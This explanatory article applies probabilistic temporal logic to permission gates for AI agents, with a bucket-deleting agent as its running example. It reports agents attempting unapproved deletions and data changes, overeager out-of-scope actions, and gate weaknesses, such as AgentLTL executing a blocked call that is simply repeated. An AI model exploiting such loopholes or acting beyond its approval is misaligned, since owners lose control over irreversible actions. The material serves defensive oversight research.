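# Probabilistic temporal logic for agent actions under uncertain approval

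## Approval rules, temporal logic and random behavior

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for statements about the order of events. Amir Pnueli proposed linear temporal logic (LTL) in 1977 as a way to state what a program must do over time, and a computer can check such a statement against a record of what the program did. Probabilistic temporal logic adds statements about how likely a given course of events is, for systems whose behavior is partly random.

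AI agents are a recent application of temporal logic. An agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that pursues a task by taking actions such as tool calls, which are structured requests to other software. Some of those actions need a person's permission, and LTL can exactly express a rule about order such as "never delete without approval". But an agent may behave differently each time it attempts the same task, and a message may only appear to give permission. A probabilistic requirement can therefore specify how likely a whole run of the agent must be to obey the rule, or how confident the system must be, when the agent acts, that the action has permission. Researchers have tested ordinary LTL rules on agents, but no established system combines them with both kinds of probability.

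### An agent that deletes files

For example, an agent might clean up a company's cloud storage. It can list the buckets (named containers of files), inspect one, send its owner a message, and issue a delete action that nobody can undo. A gate between the agent and the storage system receives each proposed action before it executes and allows it, denies it or asks a person.

A run is one complete sequence of states and actions, from the start of the task to its end. To write rules about runs, one picks a few atomic propositions, statements that are either true or false at each step. Four are enough here:

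- *delete*: the agent issues the delete action at this step.
- *approve*: an approval signal arrives, meaning an observed event that looks like permission, such as a click or a message saying "go ahead".
- *revoke*: a message arrives that withdraws permission.
- *authorized*: a person entitled to decide permits this particular deletion now.

A log can record the first three. Authorization is a fact about people and their intentions, and the log may not settle it.

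If there are several buckets, each needs its own copy of the propositions, or approval for one would apply to all of them. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026), a gate that enforces procedural manuals, handles travel bookings this way, so a distance check for Toronto–Chicago does not permit a booking for Toronto–Montreal. The examples below use one bucket unless otherwise stated.

### The operators

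LTL evaluates a formula at a position in a run. The definitions follow *Runtime Verification under Split Past and Future* (Ulus, 2026) and apply to both finite and infinite runs. ¬ means "not", and p → q is false only when p is true and q is false.

- **Next**, X φ: φ holds at the following step. In the run *list, inspect, delete*, the formula X inspect is true at the first step.
- **Always**, G φ: φ holds now and at every later step. G ¬delete is true of *list, inspect, message*.
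- **Eventually**, F φ: φ holds now or at some later step. F delete is true of *list, approve, delete*.
- **Until**, φ U ψ: ψ holds now or later, and φ holds at every step before that. (¬delete) U approve is true of *list, inspect, approve, delete*.
- **Weak until**, φ W ψ: the same, except that ψ need never happen, provided φ then holds to the end. The run *list, inspect* satisfies (¬delete) W approve. It does not satisfy (¬delete) U approve.
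- **Since**, φ S ψ: ψ held now or at some earlier step, and φ has held at every step after that one, up to and including the present. At the last step of *approve, inspect, delete*, the formula ¬revoke S approve is true. At the last step of *approve, revoke, delete* it is false.

The difference between the two kinds of until matters for approval because, under strong until, an agent that found nothing to delete, and so asked nobody, would have broken the rule.

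### Three versions of the approval rule

"Never delete without approval" has at least three readings:

- The first-approval rule, (¬delete) W approve: no deletion comes before an approval signal.
- The authorization rule, G(delete → authorized): every deletion has authorization when it happens.
- The withdrawal rule, G(delete → (¬revoke S approve)): at every deletion there is an earlier approval signal that nobody has revoked since.

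Short runs pull them apart.

| Run | First-approval | Authorization | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner approves, agent deletes | holds | holds | holds |
| Owner approves, owner revokes, agent deletes | holds | fails | fails |
| A colleague with no say over the bucket approves, agent deletes | holds | fails | holds |
| Owner approves one deletion, agent deletes twice | holds | fails | holds |
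| Agent deletes under the owner's standing permission, with no signal in the run | fails | holds | fails |

The second row shows that the first-approval rule is flawed because approvals never lapse. The rule is equivalent to G(delete → (true S approve)), and replacing "true" with ¬revoke is enough to make approvals lapse when revoked.

Past operators add no expressive power if one always evaluates formulas from the first step, as Ulus notes. The withdrawal rule has a future-only equivalent: ((¬delete) W approve) ∧ G(revoke → ((¬delete) W approve)), where ∧ means "and". But a gate stands at a moving present with the past already in hand, and there the since form is both easier to read and cheap to compute. Write *standing* for the truth value of ¬revoke S approve. At each step,

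standing now = approve now, or (no revoke now and standing at the previous step),

with *standing* false before the run begins. The gate stores one bit and never rereads the log. Ulus reports latencies of tens to hundreds of nanoseconds per observation for past-time monitors. Writing the rule out like this also exposes a corner case. If an approval and a revocation land in the same step, the approval wins. Someone who wants the opposite should write ¬revoke S (approve ∧ ¬revoke).

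The run with two deletions needs a different fix because nobody revoked anything. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate whose rules are programs in the proof language Lean. The gate accepts a confirmation only if it matches the exact action and its arguments, nobody has revoked it, and no earlier call has used it. This handles the fourth row. The third row is harder because the colleague lacks authority, but the events look exactly like those of a proper approval.

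### Safety properties and runs that end

All three formulas are safety properties, which means that every run that violates one has a "bad prefix", a finite opening stretch that no continuation can repair. Here the bad prefix ends at the offending deletion. A violation of the authorization rule is just as final, though possibly nobody can see it. By contrast, F delete ("the agent must eventually remove the approved bucket") is a liveness property. No opening stretch violates it while the run can still continue, because the agent could still delete the bucket later.

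A gate is possible because the approval rule is a safety property. The gate appends the proposed deletion to the log, checks whether the result is a bad prefix, and denies the action if it is. It doesn't have to predict the rest of the run, although some monitors do try to predict violations. The literature uses the term "safety property" inconsistently. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, applies it to any temporal-logic formula over an agent's plan, including liveness formulas.

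Textbook LTL describes infinite sequences, but an agent's task ends. On a finite run, G φ requires φ to hold at every step through the last, F φ requires φ to hold at some step by the last, and X φ is false at the last step because there is no next step. The three approval rules carry over easily. Obligations need more care because an unmet obligation fails when the run ends. Anand and colleagues treat finishing as an action and have the gate refuse it while an obligation remains open, up to a limit on the number of calls.

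### Gates that already enforce such rules

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Agent-C, which runs the check while the model generates each tool call. A developer writes rules with predicates such as Before. For the storage agent, one rule would require an approval call naming a bucket before any deletion of that bucket. The rule language has no next operator but is otherwise close to first-order LTL, a version of LTL that can also refer to data such as a bucket's name. Agent-C translates the rules into first-order logic for an automated solver. When the language model proposes a call, the solver checks whether the run could still end in compliance with the rules after that call. If it could not, Agent-C discards the proposal and the model generates another.

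The test bed was τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks (115 in retail, 50 for an airline), plus 17 adversarial tasks for each setting. The share of tasks in which the agent conformed to policy rose from 77.4% to 100% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% with GPT-5, both models from 2025. The later conference version of *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* reports that utility, the share of tasks completed correctly and within policy, also rose, from 66.1% to 69.3% with Claude and from 61.0% to 64.3% with GPT-5. Kamath and colleagues prove that the calls Agent-C lets through satisfy the formal rules, so a correct implementation should score 100% against those rules. The gain in utility is more informative, since blocking calls could easily have kept the agents from completing their tasks.

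*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) stays closer to textbook LTL. It has the future operators above but no "since" operator, so a rule about withdrawn approval would have to take the future-only form. Before each call executes, AgentLTL checks the run so far plus the proposed call. It blocks calls that complete a bad prefix and checks liveness rules only after the run ends. Elkoussy and Perez tested it on seven models with synthetic arithmetic tools, scoring each run by the weighted share of rules it satisfied. In block-and-warn mode, five of the seven models improved. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score rose from 0.596 to 0.867, while Qwen3-Next-80B's fell from 0.874 to 0.829.

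Block-and-warn would be the wrong mode for deletions, however. If the agent immediately repeats a blocked call with the same arguments, AgentLTL treats the repetition as a deliberate override and executes the call, so an agent could delete a bucket by making the same call twice in a row. The stricter soft-block mode has no such override and ends the run after repeated violations.

Agent-C and AgentLTL both have a predicate named Before, but define it differently enough to change which runs pass. In Agent-C, a run with no deletion trivially satisfies a Before rule about deletions. In AgentLTL, Before compares the first occurrence of each of two calls and is false if either never occurs, so a run in which the agent cautiously deletes nothing would fail.

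Approval rules catch unapproved actions that agents actually attempt. In tests of five Qwen models on an updated version of τ-bench, LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls. Sankar and colleagues count 338 of these as attempts to change data without the customer's confirmation.

### What a yes or no leaves out

Elkoussy and Perez point out that AgentLTL's verdict on a recorded run is deterministic, even if the agent that produced it behaves randomly. This makes the verdict useful for scoring, but it covers only that run. Anand and colleagues model the agent as sampling each call from a probability distribution that depends on the history so far, so another run of the same task may diverge at the first call.

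For this reason they report the probability that an agent succeeds on all five of five attempts at a task. This measure is harsh, because an agent that succeeds on 90% of attempts, independently, gets five out of five only about 59% of the time. On this measure, GPT-5.4 mini scored 34% on one set of airline tasks without their gate and 61% with it. The simulated customer also adds variation. Kamath and colleagues repeated their experiments three times for this reason, even though they had set the sampling temperature of several agents to zero, which removes most of a model's randomness.

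If the gate checks every call and evaluates every proposition correctly, no run violates the rule, whatever the agent samples. The remaining risk comes from calls that bypass the gate and propositions that the gate evaluates incorrectly.

The second problem is the serious one for approval. Agent-C's experiments record the customer's consent through a tool named action_confirmed, which the researchers added to the agent's own tool set. The solver can verify that this call came first, but not that the customer really agreed. LeanGuard is stricter about where its evidence comes from, but Sankar and colleagues state that their proofs do not cover turning free-form dialogue into a consent record. In their tests, a separate model call stood in for the confirmation screen, and its mistakes could produce false evidence of consent. MENTOR uses a language model to turn task descriptions and free-text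 tool outputs into propositions, which Anand and colleagues acknowledge adds variability.

So a gate can enforce the withdrawal rule perfectly while the authorization rule fails. How often that happens depends on how reliable the approval signals are, which is measurable. Reasoning about it takes two pieces of probability theory.

### Conditional probability and Markov chains

The conditional probability of A given B is the probability that both hold, divided by the probability of B:

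P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided P(B) is above zero.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the storage agent proposes 1,000 deletions. An approval signal precedes 800 of them, and 760 of those are authorized. Then P(authorized | signal) = 760/800 = 0.95. Of the 200 without a signal, 20 are authorized through a standing permission, so P(signal | authorized) = 760/780, or about 0.97. The gate needs the first probability, because it receives the signal and must determine whether the deletion is authorized. A test that starts with deletions known to be authorized and counts how many had a signal would estimate the second. The two probabilities are close here only because the number of deletions with a signal (800) is close to the number authorized (780).

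A Markov chain is a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current state. Here is a small one for the agent, again with invented numbers:

- From *reviewing*, the agent asks the owner with probability 0.90, stops with probability 0.08, and deletes without asking with probability 0.02.
- From *asking*, it receives an approval signal with probability 0.70 and otherwise stops.
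- From *approved*, it deletes with probability 1.

The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of its steps. For example, the run in which the agent reviews, asks, gets approval and deletes has probability 0.90 × 0.70 × 1 = 0.63. The only run that breaks the first-approval rule has probability 0.02, so the result is that 98% of runs obey the rule, rather than a yes or no. A probabilistic logic can set a bound on that percentage.

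A storage owner might prefer to know the share of deletions that lack an approval signal. Deletions occur in 65% of runs, and 2% of runs contain a deletion without a signal, so this share is 0.02/0.65, or about 3.1%. If the agent asked for approval less often and stopped instead, the share of runs without such a deletion would stay at 98%, but the share of deletions that lack a signal would rise above 3.1%. The agent could therefore meet a requirement on runs while failing a requirement on deletions.

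The Markov condition looks false for an agent built on a language model, because its next call can depend on everything in its context. The usual remedy is to include the relevant history in the state. "Reviewing with an approval standing" and "reviewing with none" then become separate states with their own probabilities. The single bit from the withdrawal rule distinguishes them, but other parts of the history are harder to compress. If the agent becomes more likely to skip asking for approval after an owner has ignored three messages, a chain that does not count ignored messages will give the wrong probability of an unapproved deletion.

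## What makes an approval uncertain

The gate observes approval signals and usually has to infer authorization from them. It therefore has at best a probability that the authorization rule holds, which is the rule the storage owner cares about.

A signal establishes authorization if five conditions hold: the gate read it correctly, it covers this deletion, it still stands, the approver was entitled to decide, and the approver looked at the request. By the chain rule of probability, the chance that all five hold is the product of each one's chance given that the earlier ones hold. With an invented figure of 98% for each, the product is 0.98⁵, or about 90%. The probability of authorization is somewhat higher, because a deletion can be authorized even when one of these conditions fails. For example, an owner who approves a request without looking at it will often have wanted the deletion anyway.

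### Five ways the signal can mislead

Suppose the agent messages the owner about a bucket and she replies, "Can we delete this one?" If the component that turns messages into propositions records her question as *approve*, every later check relies on a permission she never gave. The random quantity is the component's output for a given message, which can vary even for the same message if the component is a language model. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, studied permission checkers, models that decide in place of a person whether a user's request authorizes an action. They collected three sets of verdicts on the same 24 out-of-scope actions from the checker in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The checker approved 13 of the actions in one set, 10 in another and 16 in the third.

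An approval can also be genuine and correctly read but not cover the action. The owner writes "clean up the old staging buckets", and the agent deletes one that has "staging" in its name but belongs to another team. Here it is uncertain which deletions she meant to permit, so the gate needs the probability that this is one of them.

Yang and colleagues ran Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code on 128 operations tasks, such as deleting stale files, each with a reference answer listing the permitted targets. The agents proposed 143 out-of-scope actions. Claude Code's checker approved 54% of them, Codex's 93% and Qwen Code's 80%. For 132 of the 143, the rule that the action broke appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. When the researchers added a sentence to each request stating its scope and resubmitted the same actions, the share approved fell from 67–92%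 to 8–26%, and the checkers also blocked fewer authorized actions. Without that sentence, more capable models did no better in Codex and Qwen Code, and extra information about the targets did not reduce approvals of out-of-scope actions overall.

Most of this uncertainty was therefore about something nobody had written down, so even a better reader could not have recovered it from the request. The improvement is a best case, however, because the researchers took the added sentences from the reference answers, whereas a real owner's statement of scope would have gaps.

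It can also be unclear whether approving an action covers its consequences. *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) gives an example in which a customer can approve the exact booking and payment without approving the $152 forfeiture that comes with them. Similarly, an owner who approves deleting a bucket may not know that a public website loads images from it.

Permission can also lapse. For example, the owner approves the deletion on Monday, a colleague moves payroll records into the bucket on Tuesday, and the agent deletes the bucket on Wednesday. The withdrawal rule covers only revocations that are logged. The time at which permission ends is random and may fall before or after the deletion. If approvals lapse unseen with probability 1% an hour (again an invented figure), a day-old approval still holds with probability 0.99²⁴, or about 79%.

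*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reviews 17 published advisories about since-fixed flaws in three agent products. In 12 of them, the approval did not cover what the agent executed, and in five, it remained in force after the facts it depended on had changed. The paper also tests whether five models would respect a change in authority during a task. When nothing signalled the change, all five mostly went ahead without authority, even when they could have looked it up. Timely notice prevented nearly all unauthorised effects for three of the models and fewer for the other two.

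Checking authorization again at the moment of action can remove much of this uncertainty. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) reports a scripted test of 112 operations whose authority was outdated, for example because it had been revoked or had expired. A static check rejected none of them, while a check that looked up the current authorization each time rejected all 112. Such a lookup can't detect a change that no system has recorded, as when the owner changes her mind and tells only a colleague.

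A gate can also wrongly allow an action if it checks for lapses and scope separately. Suppose the owner approves the deletion on Monday, new files arrive, and on Tuesday she approves it again for the new contents, then revokes only Tuesday's approval. Monday's approval is still in force but covers the old contents, and the approval that matches the present contents has been revoked. Both checks pass because one approval is in force and another matches the present contents, even though no single approval meets both conditions. Santos-Grueiro therefore requires a single approval to meet every condition, and gives a machine-checked proof that testing the conditions one by one is not enough.

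When the colleague with no authority over the bucket approves its deletion, the uncertainty is instead about who sent the approval and what that person may decide. An access list can often settle this if the gate has one and can identify the sender. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) audited four open-source runtimes, the software that connects a model to chat channels and tools. None passes the model a stable user identifier or a list of what the user may do.

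Siu and colleagues gave ten models 135 pairs of scenarios. Both scenarios in a pair contain the same request but differ in one field, such as whether the runtime has verified a document's author, so that the model should act in one and refuse in the other. Without that information, the two scenarios looked identical. The models carried out the request in both scenarios for 55% of pairs and got both right for 5.8%, which reflects only random variation. With verified sources and a list of permissions, the models got both right for 49% of pairs, but they still failed to carry out 37% of the authorized requests. Siu and colleagues conclude that the surrounding software should check authorization, rather than the model.

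Finally, even if the owner is entitled to decide and the prompt names the right bucket, she may click "approve" without reading it because it is the sixtieth prompt of the day. Whether that click authorizes the deletion is partly a matter of definition, and her employer may well treat it as binding. But a gate meant to prevent unwanted deletions has to establish whether she permits this one, and her click is evidence of that only to the extent that she would have refused a deletion she did not want. Her response is the random quantity, described by the probability that she approves a good action and the probability that she approves a bad one. If the two are equal, her click gives no information about whether the action is good.

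### Anthropic's data on clicks and classifiers

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that "auto mode" would become the default in Claude Code on most subscription plans. In this mode a language-model classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. The announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so this rate does not establish that users are careless. The announcement also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of permission requests. But people also reject plans because they are poor, so the comparison is weak evidence about attention to risk.

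In a controlled experiment, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded the tester's answer. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. A classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

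Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. An approver's error rate therefore seems to depend on how many prompts they have already seen. But each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the early and late rates come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked through them faster from the start.

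The results also warrant caution because Anthropic sells the product and published them in support of a change to it. In addition, the testers were not working on their own code, so a bad command would not have harmed them. Developers with their own files at risk might check commands more carefully.

Whether an action is dangerous is also separate from whether it is authorized. An owner who asks for a bucket to be deleted has authorized a dangerous action, while an agent that reads a colleague's messages may destroy nothing and still lack permission. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) builds a benchmark on this distinction, with 50 scenarios in four authorization contexts each. Yang and colleagues found that a checker can confuse the two even after identifying the missing permission. Codex's checker rates authorization and risk separately. Once the requests stated their scope,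 it rated 76 of 84 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorized. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk.

One of Anthropic's comparisons comes closer to measuring authorization because it counts severe harmful actions that the user had not explicitly asked for. These occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. However, the sample contained only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, a model did the grading, and users were not randomly assigned to a mode.

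*How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Anthropic tested an earlier version of the classifier on actions from its own staff's sessions. The classifier blocked 0.4% of benign actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls. It let through 17% of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly took a real sign of the user's consent to cover the action.

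Outside tests on harder cases produced much higher error rates. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code tasks that deliberately left the permitted scope unclear. Auto mode missed 81.0% of out-of-scope actions overall. Among the actions the classifier evaluated, it missed 70.3% of those out of scope and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference between their results and Anthropic's 17% to the different workload. Yang and colleagues later ran the same tasks on a newer version and found a 54% miss rate and a 37% false-block rate. Error rates depend on the mix of requests as well as the classifier, so the 17% is not a reliable estimate for an operator whose users write vague requests.

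### Independent measurements of human approvers

Other researchers have found people blocking far more bad actions than Anthropic's testers did. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers judged 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. With a conventional prompt, people approved 55.0% of unsafe requests and 91.7% of benign ones. A second group approved 24.2% and 85.8% using an interface that restated the user's original restriction and spelled out the combined effect of the pending action and earlier steps. Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts, since a plain chronological log of the same facts gave 32.5% and 87.5%, and the difference between the log and the new interface could be chance.

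In the preregistered study *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of those seven and allowed 94.1% of the required ones. The remaining 40.4% may not all have been errors, because participants were supervising their own assistant, and someone who approves $12 of travel insurance that the task did not mention may simply want it. Yan therefore scores task authorization and personal preference separately. In the group that reviewed every action, about 75% of outcomes matched the preferences participants had stated beforehand.

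The largest data set comes from a browser game. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, published on scalex.dev by the game's author, analyzes about 409,000 decisions made under time pressure. The average player missed a third of the threats, and 7% of players approved every prompt. The miss rate for obviously destructive commands was only 11.7%, compared with 86.4% for the clearly dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment.

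Much of this spread is likely due to how often bad requests appeared. They made up half of the requests in Hossain's study, 7 of 18 in Yan's and about 34% in the game, which also warned its players. Anthropic's testers saw one in a whole session. People who expect a bad request every second or third time have a reason to read closely. The studies differ in many other ways, so this explanation is only plausible, but it suggests that the studies with frequent bad requests overstate how well people do in ordinary work.

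Developers also report approving agent actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke et al., 2026), 64% of 203 developers said they often do this for at least one type of action. The share was 61% even among those who carefully review most or all of the code their agents write. Of the 107 practitioners surveyed in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao et al., 2026), 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 20.6% said they approve by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time.

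Approvers can also miss defects when they do inspect the work. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes 36 people who ran tests and inspected an agent's output but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks while their success at finding defects varied widely, so asking approvers how sure they are would help little in judging whether an approval is reliable.

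### Bayes' rule for a single approval

Bayes' rule converts these error rates into the probability the gate needs. Let p be the share of proposed actions that are bad, b the probability that the approver passes a bad action, and g the probability that the approver passes a good one. Then

P(bad | approved) = p·b / (p·b + (1 − p)·g).

Suppose that 1% of proposed actions are bad. For a click, b = 0.864 from Anthropic's experiment and g = 0.97 from its approval rate. The probability that an approved action is bad is then 0.00864 / (0.00864 + 0.9603), or about 0.9%, barely below the original 1%. For the classifier, b = 0.17 and g = 0.996, so the probability is 0.0017 / (0.0017 + 0.98604), or about 0.17%.

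The table applies the same calculation to the other measurements.

| Approver | Bad actions passed | Good actions passed | Bad share after approval, from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's click (Anthropic) | 86.4% | 97% | 0.89% |
| Conventional prompt (Hossain and colleagues) | 55.0% | 91.7% | 0.60% |
| Approval of every action (Yan) | 40.4% | 94.1% | 0.43% |
| Prompt that spells out the combined effect (Hossain and colleagues) | 24.2% | 85.8% | 0.28% |
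| Auto mode classifier (Anthropic) | 17% | 99.6% | 0.17% |
| Claude Code checker, scope unstated (Yang and colleagues) | 54% | 63% | 0.85% |
| Claude Code checker, scope stated (Yang and colleagues) | 8% | 98% | 0.08% |

An approval multiplies the odds that an action is bad by the ratio b/g, which is about 0.89 for the click and 0.17 for the classifier. An approver who passes everything has a ratio of 1, which leaves the odds unchanged. For the Codex and Qwen Code checkers on requests with unstated scope, the ratio is slightly above 1, so their approval would slightly raise the odds that an action is bad. However, Yang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the block rates for authorized and out-of-scope actions for any of the three checkers, so a ratio of 1 is the safer reading.

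The inputs come from different datasets, and "bad" means different things in different rows. It means clearly dangerous for the click, overeager for the classifier, and outside the task or the user's restriction in the rest. In the click calculation, b comes from paid testers and g from real users. The users' 97% covers all prompts rather than only good ones, but if 1% of prompts are bad, g would still be about 97%. The classifier's 17% is nine misses in 52, so sampling error alone allows anything from roughly 9% to 30%, which would put the final figure between about 0.1% and 0.3%. The rows for Hossain's and Yan's participants are probably too favorable, because they combine a 1% rate of bad actions with error rates measured when bad actions were common.

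The assumption that 1% of proposed actions are bad also heavily affects the answer. If 10% are bad, then 9.0% of the actions that pass a click are bad, compared with 1.9% of those that pass the classifier.

A gate's belief is the probability it assigns to a fact given what it has observed so far. If 1% of proposed actions are bad, the gate's belief that an action is good is 99.0% before the approval click and 99.1% after it. Nearly all of that confidence comes from the assumption that the agent rarely proposes anything bad, which also limits what the gate gains by asking an inattentive approver. Further evidence can raise the belief, but a second click from the same tired owner is not independent of the first, so multiplying the odds of a bad action by 0.89 again would overstate the second click's value.

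## Requiring that a run obeys the rule with a given probability

Since approval signals can mislead, a storage owner might require only that "deletes are authorized with 99% probability" instead of "every deletion is authorized". The weaker requirement doesn't specify whether the 99% is a share of runs, deletions or something else. The standard answer, which computer scientists developed in the 1980s and 1990s for verifying randomized programs, applies the probability to the whole run.

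A run requirement, written P≥p[φ], requires that a run obeys the temporal rule φ with probability at least p. Here φ is a formula about runs, such as the LTL rules above, and p is a number from 0 to 1. The requirement holds in a state of a Markov chain if the runs from that state that satisfy φ have total probability at least p.

In the small chain for the storage agent, 98% of runs from *reviewing* obey the first-approval rule. So P≥0.98[(¬delete) W approve] holds in *reviewing*, but the same formula with 0.99 does not. In *asking*, P≥1[(¬delete) W approve] holds, because from there the agent deletes only after an approval signal.

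A single run cannot show that an agent violates a run requirement with p below 1. A log with an unapproved deletion violates the first-approval rule, but an agent that meets the 98% requirement can still occasionally produce such a log. Checking the requirement therefore takes either a model of the agent or many recorded runs.

### Probabilities for sets of runs

The small chain has only four possible runs, with probabilities 0.63, 0.27, 0.08 and 0.02, so one can add up the probabilities of the runs that obey the rule. This does not work for an agent that can continue indefinitely. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, for example, each infinite sequence of results has probability zero, so adding up the probabilities of individual sequences is not useful.

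The solution is to assign probabilities first to cylinder sets, each of which contains all the runs that begin with a given finite sequence of states. *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification* (Courcoubetis and Yannakakis, 1995) defines the probability of a cylinder set as the probability of the first state times the probability of each later step in the sequence. These probabilities determine the probability of every set built from cylinder sets by taking complements and countable unions. *Bounded Satisfiability for PCTL* (2012) notes that some sets of runs cannot be built this way and have no probability. But the runs that satisfy an LTL formula always form a set with a well-defined probability, which Courcoubetis and Yannakakis credit Moshe Vardi with proving in 1985.

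For example, suppose that each time the agent asks, the owner approves with probability 0.7, refuses with probability 0.1, and otherwise doesn't answer, in which case the agent asks again. "The owner eventually approves" is the union of infinitely many non-overlapping cylinder sets, one for approval at the first request, one for approval at the second, and so on. Its probability is

0.7 + 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.2² × 0.7 + … = 0.7 / (1 − 0.2) = 0.875.

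Runs that end fit into this scheme if we treat them as staying in their last state forever, as Courcoubetis and Yannakakis do. This convention makes no difference to the three approval rules, but it does affect "next", because X φ is false at the last step of a finite run but can be true if that step repeats.

### A family of logics

According to Courcoubetis and Yannakakis, early work on probabilistic programs allowed only one bound, counting a program as correct if it satisfied its specification with probability one. For liveness properties, this is weaker than requiring success on every run. If the owner above never refused and answered each request with probability 0.9, she would eventually answer with probability one, although an endless run of silence would still be possible.

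For approval rules, obeying the rule with probability one is equivalent to obeying it on every possible run. Approval rules are safety properties, so any violation occurs within a finite opening of the run, and every opening that the chain allows has a probability above zero. An owner who wants to tolerate occasional mistakes needs a bound below one, which several logics provide.

**Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL)** is the version that Hans Hansson and Bengt Jonsson published in 1994. It derives from computation tree logic, which has operators for "on every path from here" and "on some path from here". PCTL replaces both with P. Each temporal operator must stand directly inside its own P, and the until operator can carry a limit on the number of steps. The authorization rule with a 99% bound becomes

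P≤0.01[F(delete ∧ ¬authorized)],

which limits the probability that an unauthorized deletion ever happens. The first-approval rule becomes P≤0.01[(¬approve) U (delete ∧ ¬approve)]. PCTL has no "since" operator, so it cannot directly express the withdrawal rule. But if the state includes the bit *standing*, which the gate computes anyway, then P≤0.01[F(delete ∧ ¬standing)] does the job.

Because P formulas are true or false in a state, they can also appear inside one another. This makes it possible to limit the risk of each step:

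P≥1[G P≤0.01[X(delete ∧ ¬standing)]].

In every state that the agent can reach, the probability that the next step is a deletion without standing approval must be at most 1%. The storage agent fails because this probability is 2% from *reviewing*. Replacing the inner X with F would forbid such deletions altogether, even though the formula would still look like a limit on future risk. In a state where such a deletion occurs, F ("eventually") is already true with probability 1, which exceeds 0.01.

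**LTL with a probability bound** puts a single P around any LTL formula. This allows several conditions on the same run, as in

P≥0.99[G(delete → standing) ∧ F report],

where *report* means that the agent sends the owner a summary. PCTL can only bound the two conditions separately. If each holds in exactly 99% of runs, both hold together in anything from 98% to 99% of runs, so the separate bounds do not guarantee the joint one. On the other hand, a single outer P cannot limit the risk of each step.

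PCTL\* allows nested P operators and arbitrary LTL formulas inside P, so it contains both PCTL and LTL with a probability bound. *Lazy Probabilistic Model Checking without Determinisation* (2013) reports that checking a model against a PCTL formula is tractable, while checking it against an LTL formula takes more computation.

The names of these logics vary between papers. *Lazy Probabilistic Model Checking without Determinisation* uses "PLTL" for LTL with probabilities, but elsewhere "PLTL" often means LTL with past operators such as "since", which has no probabilities. The withdrawal rule as first written, G(delete → (¬revoke S approve)), is a PLTL formula only in the second sense. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis write "PTL" for ordinary LTL.

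### Finite runs and contradictory requirements

Researchers studying business processes wanted a probabilistic logic for runs that end. In *Temporal Logics Over Finite Traces with Uncertainty*, Maggi, Montali and Peñaloza (2019) extend LTL on finite runs with one operator, which bounds the probability that a formula holds at the next step. They evaluate formulas on a finite tree whose branches have probabilities, and every branch remains possible until someone observes which one the process took.

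A simpler fragment, PLTLf⁰, allows the probability operator only in front of a complete LTL formula. The operator then bounds the proportion of runs that satisfy the formula, so a requirement in this fragment is an ordinary run requirement on finite runs.

In the fragment, one can determine whether a set of requirements contradicts itself, but PCTL has no general method for this. *The General and Finite Satisfiability Problems for PCTL are Undecidable* (2024) proves that no algorithm can determine, for every PCTL formula, whether some Markov chain satisfies it, even among finite chains only. *The Satisfiability and Validity Problems for Probabilistic Computational Tree Logic* (2025) strengthens the result to "highly undecidable", a term for problems even harder than the halting problem. One can still check a PCTL formula against a particular finite model of an agent.

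Suppose a company sets three targets for its storage agent: at least 60% of runs delete a bucket, the agent obtains an approval signal in at most 50% of runs (so as not to bother owners), and at least 98% of runs obey the first-approval rule. The method of Maggi and colleagues lists every combination of satisfied and violated formulas, here 2³ = 8. It then discards the impossible ones. For instance, a run with no deletion cannot break the first-approval rule, and a run with a deletion but no approval signal cannot obey it. Five combinations remain:

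- approval, then deletion
- deletion first, approval later
- deletion, no approval
- approval, no deletion
- neither.

Each kind of run gets an unknown share of all runs. The shares must add up to one and meet the three targets, which gives a set of linear inequalities. In this case they have no solution, so no agent could meet the targets. At most 50% of runs contain an approval signal, and at most 2% may contain a deletion but no approval signal, so at most 52% can contain a deletion, which is too few to meet the targets.

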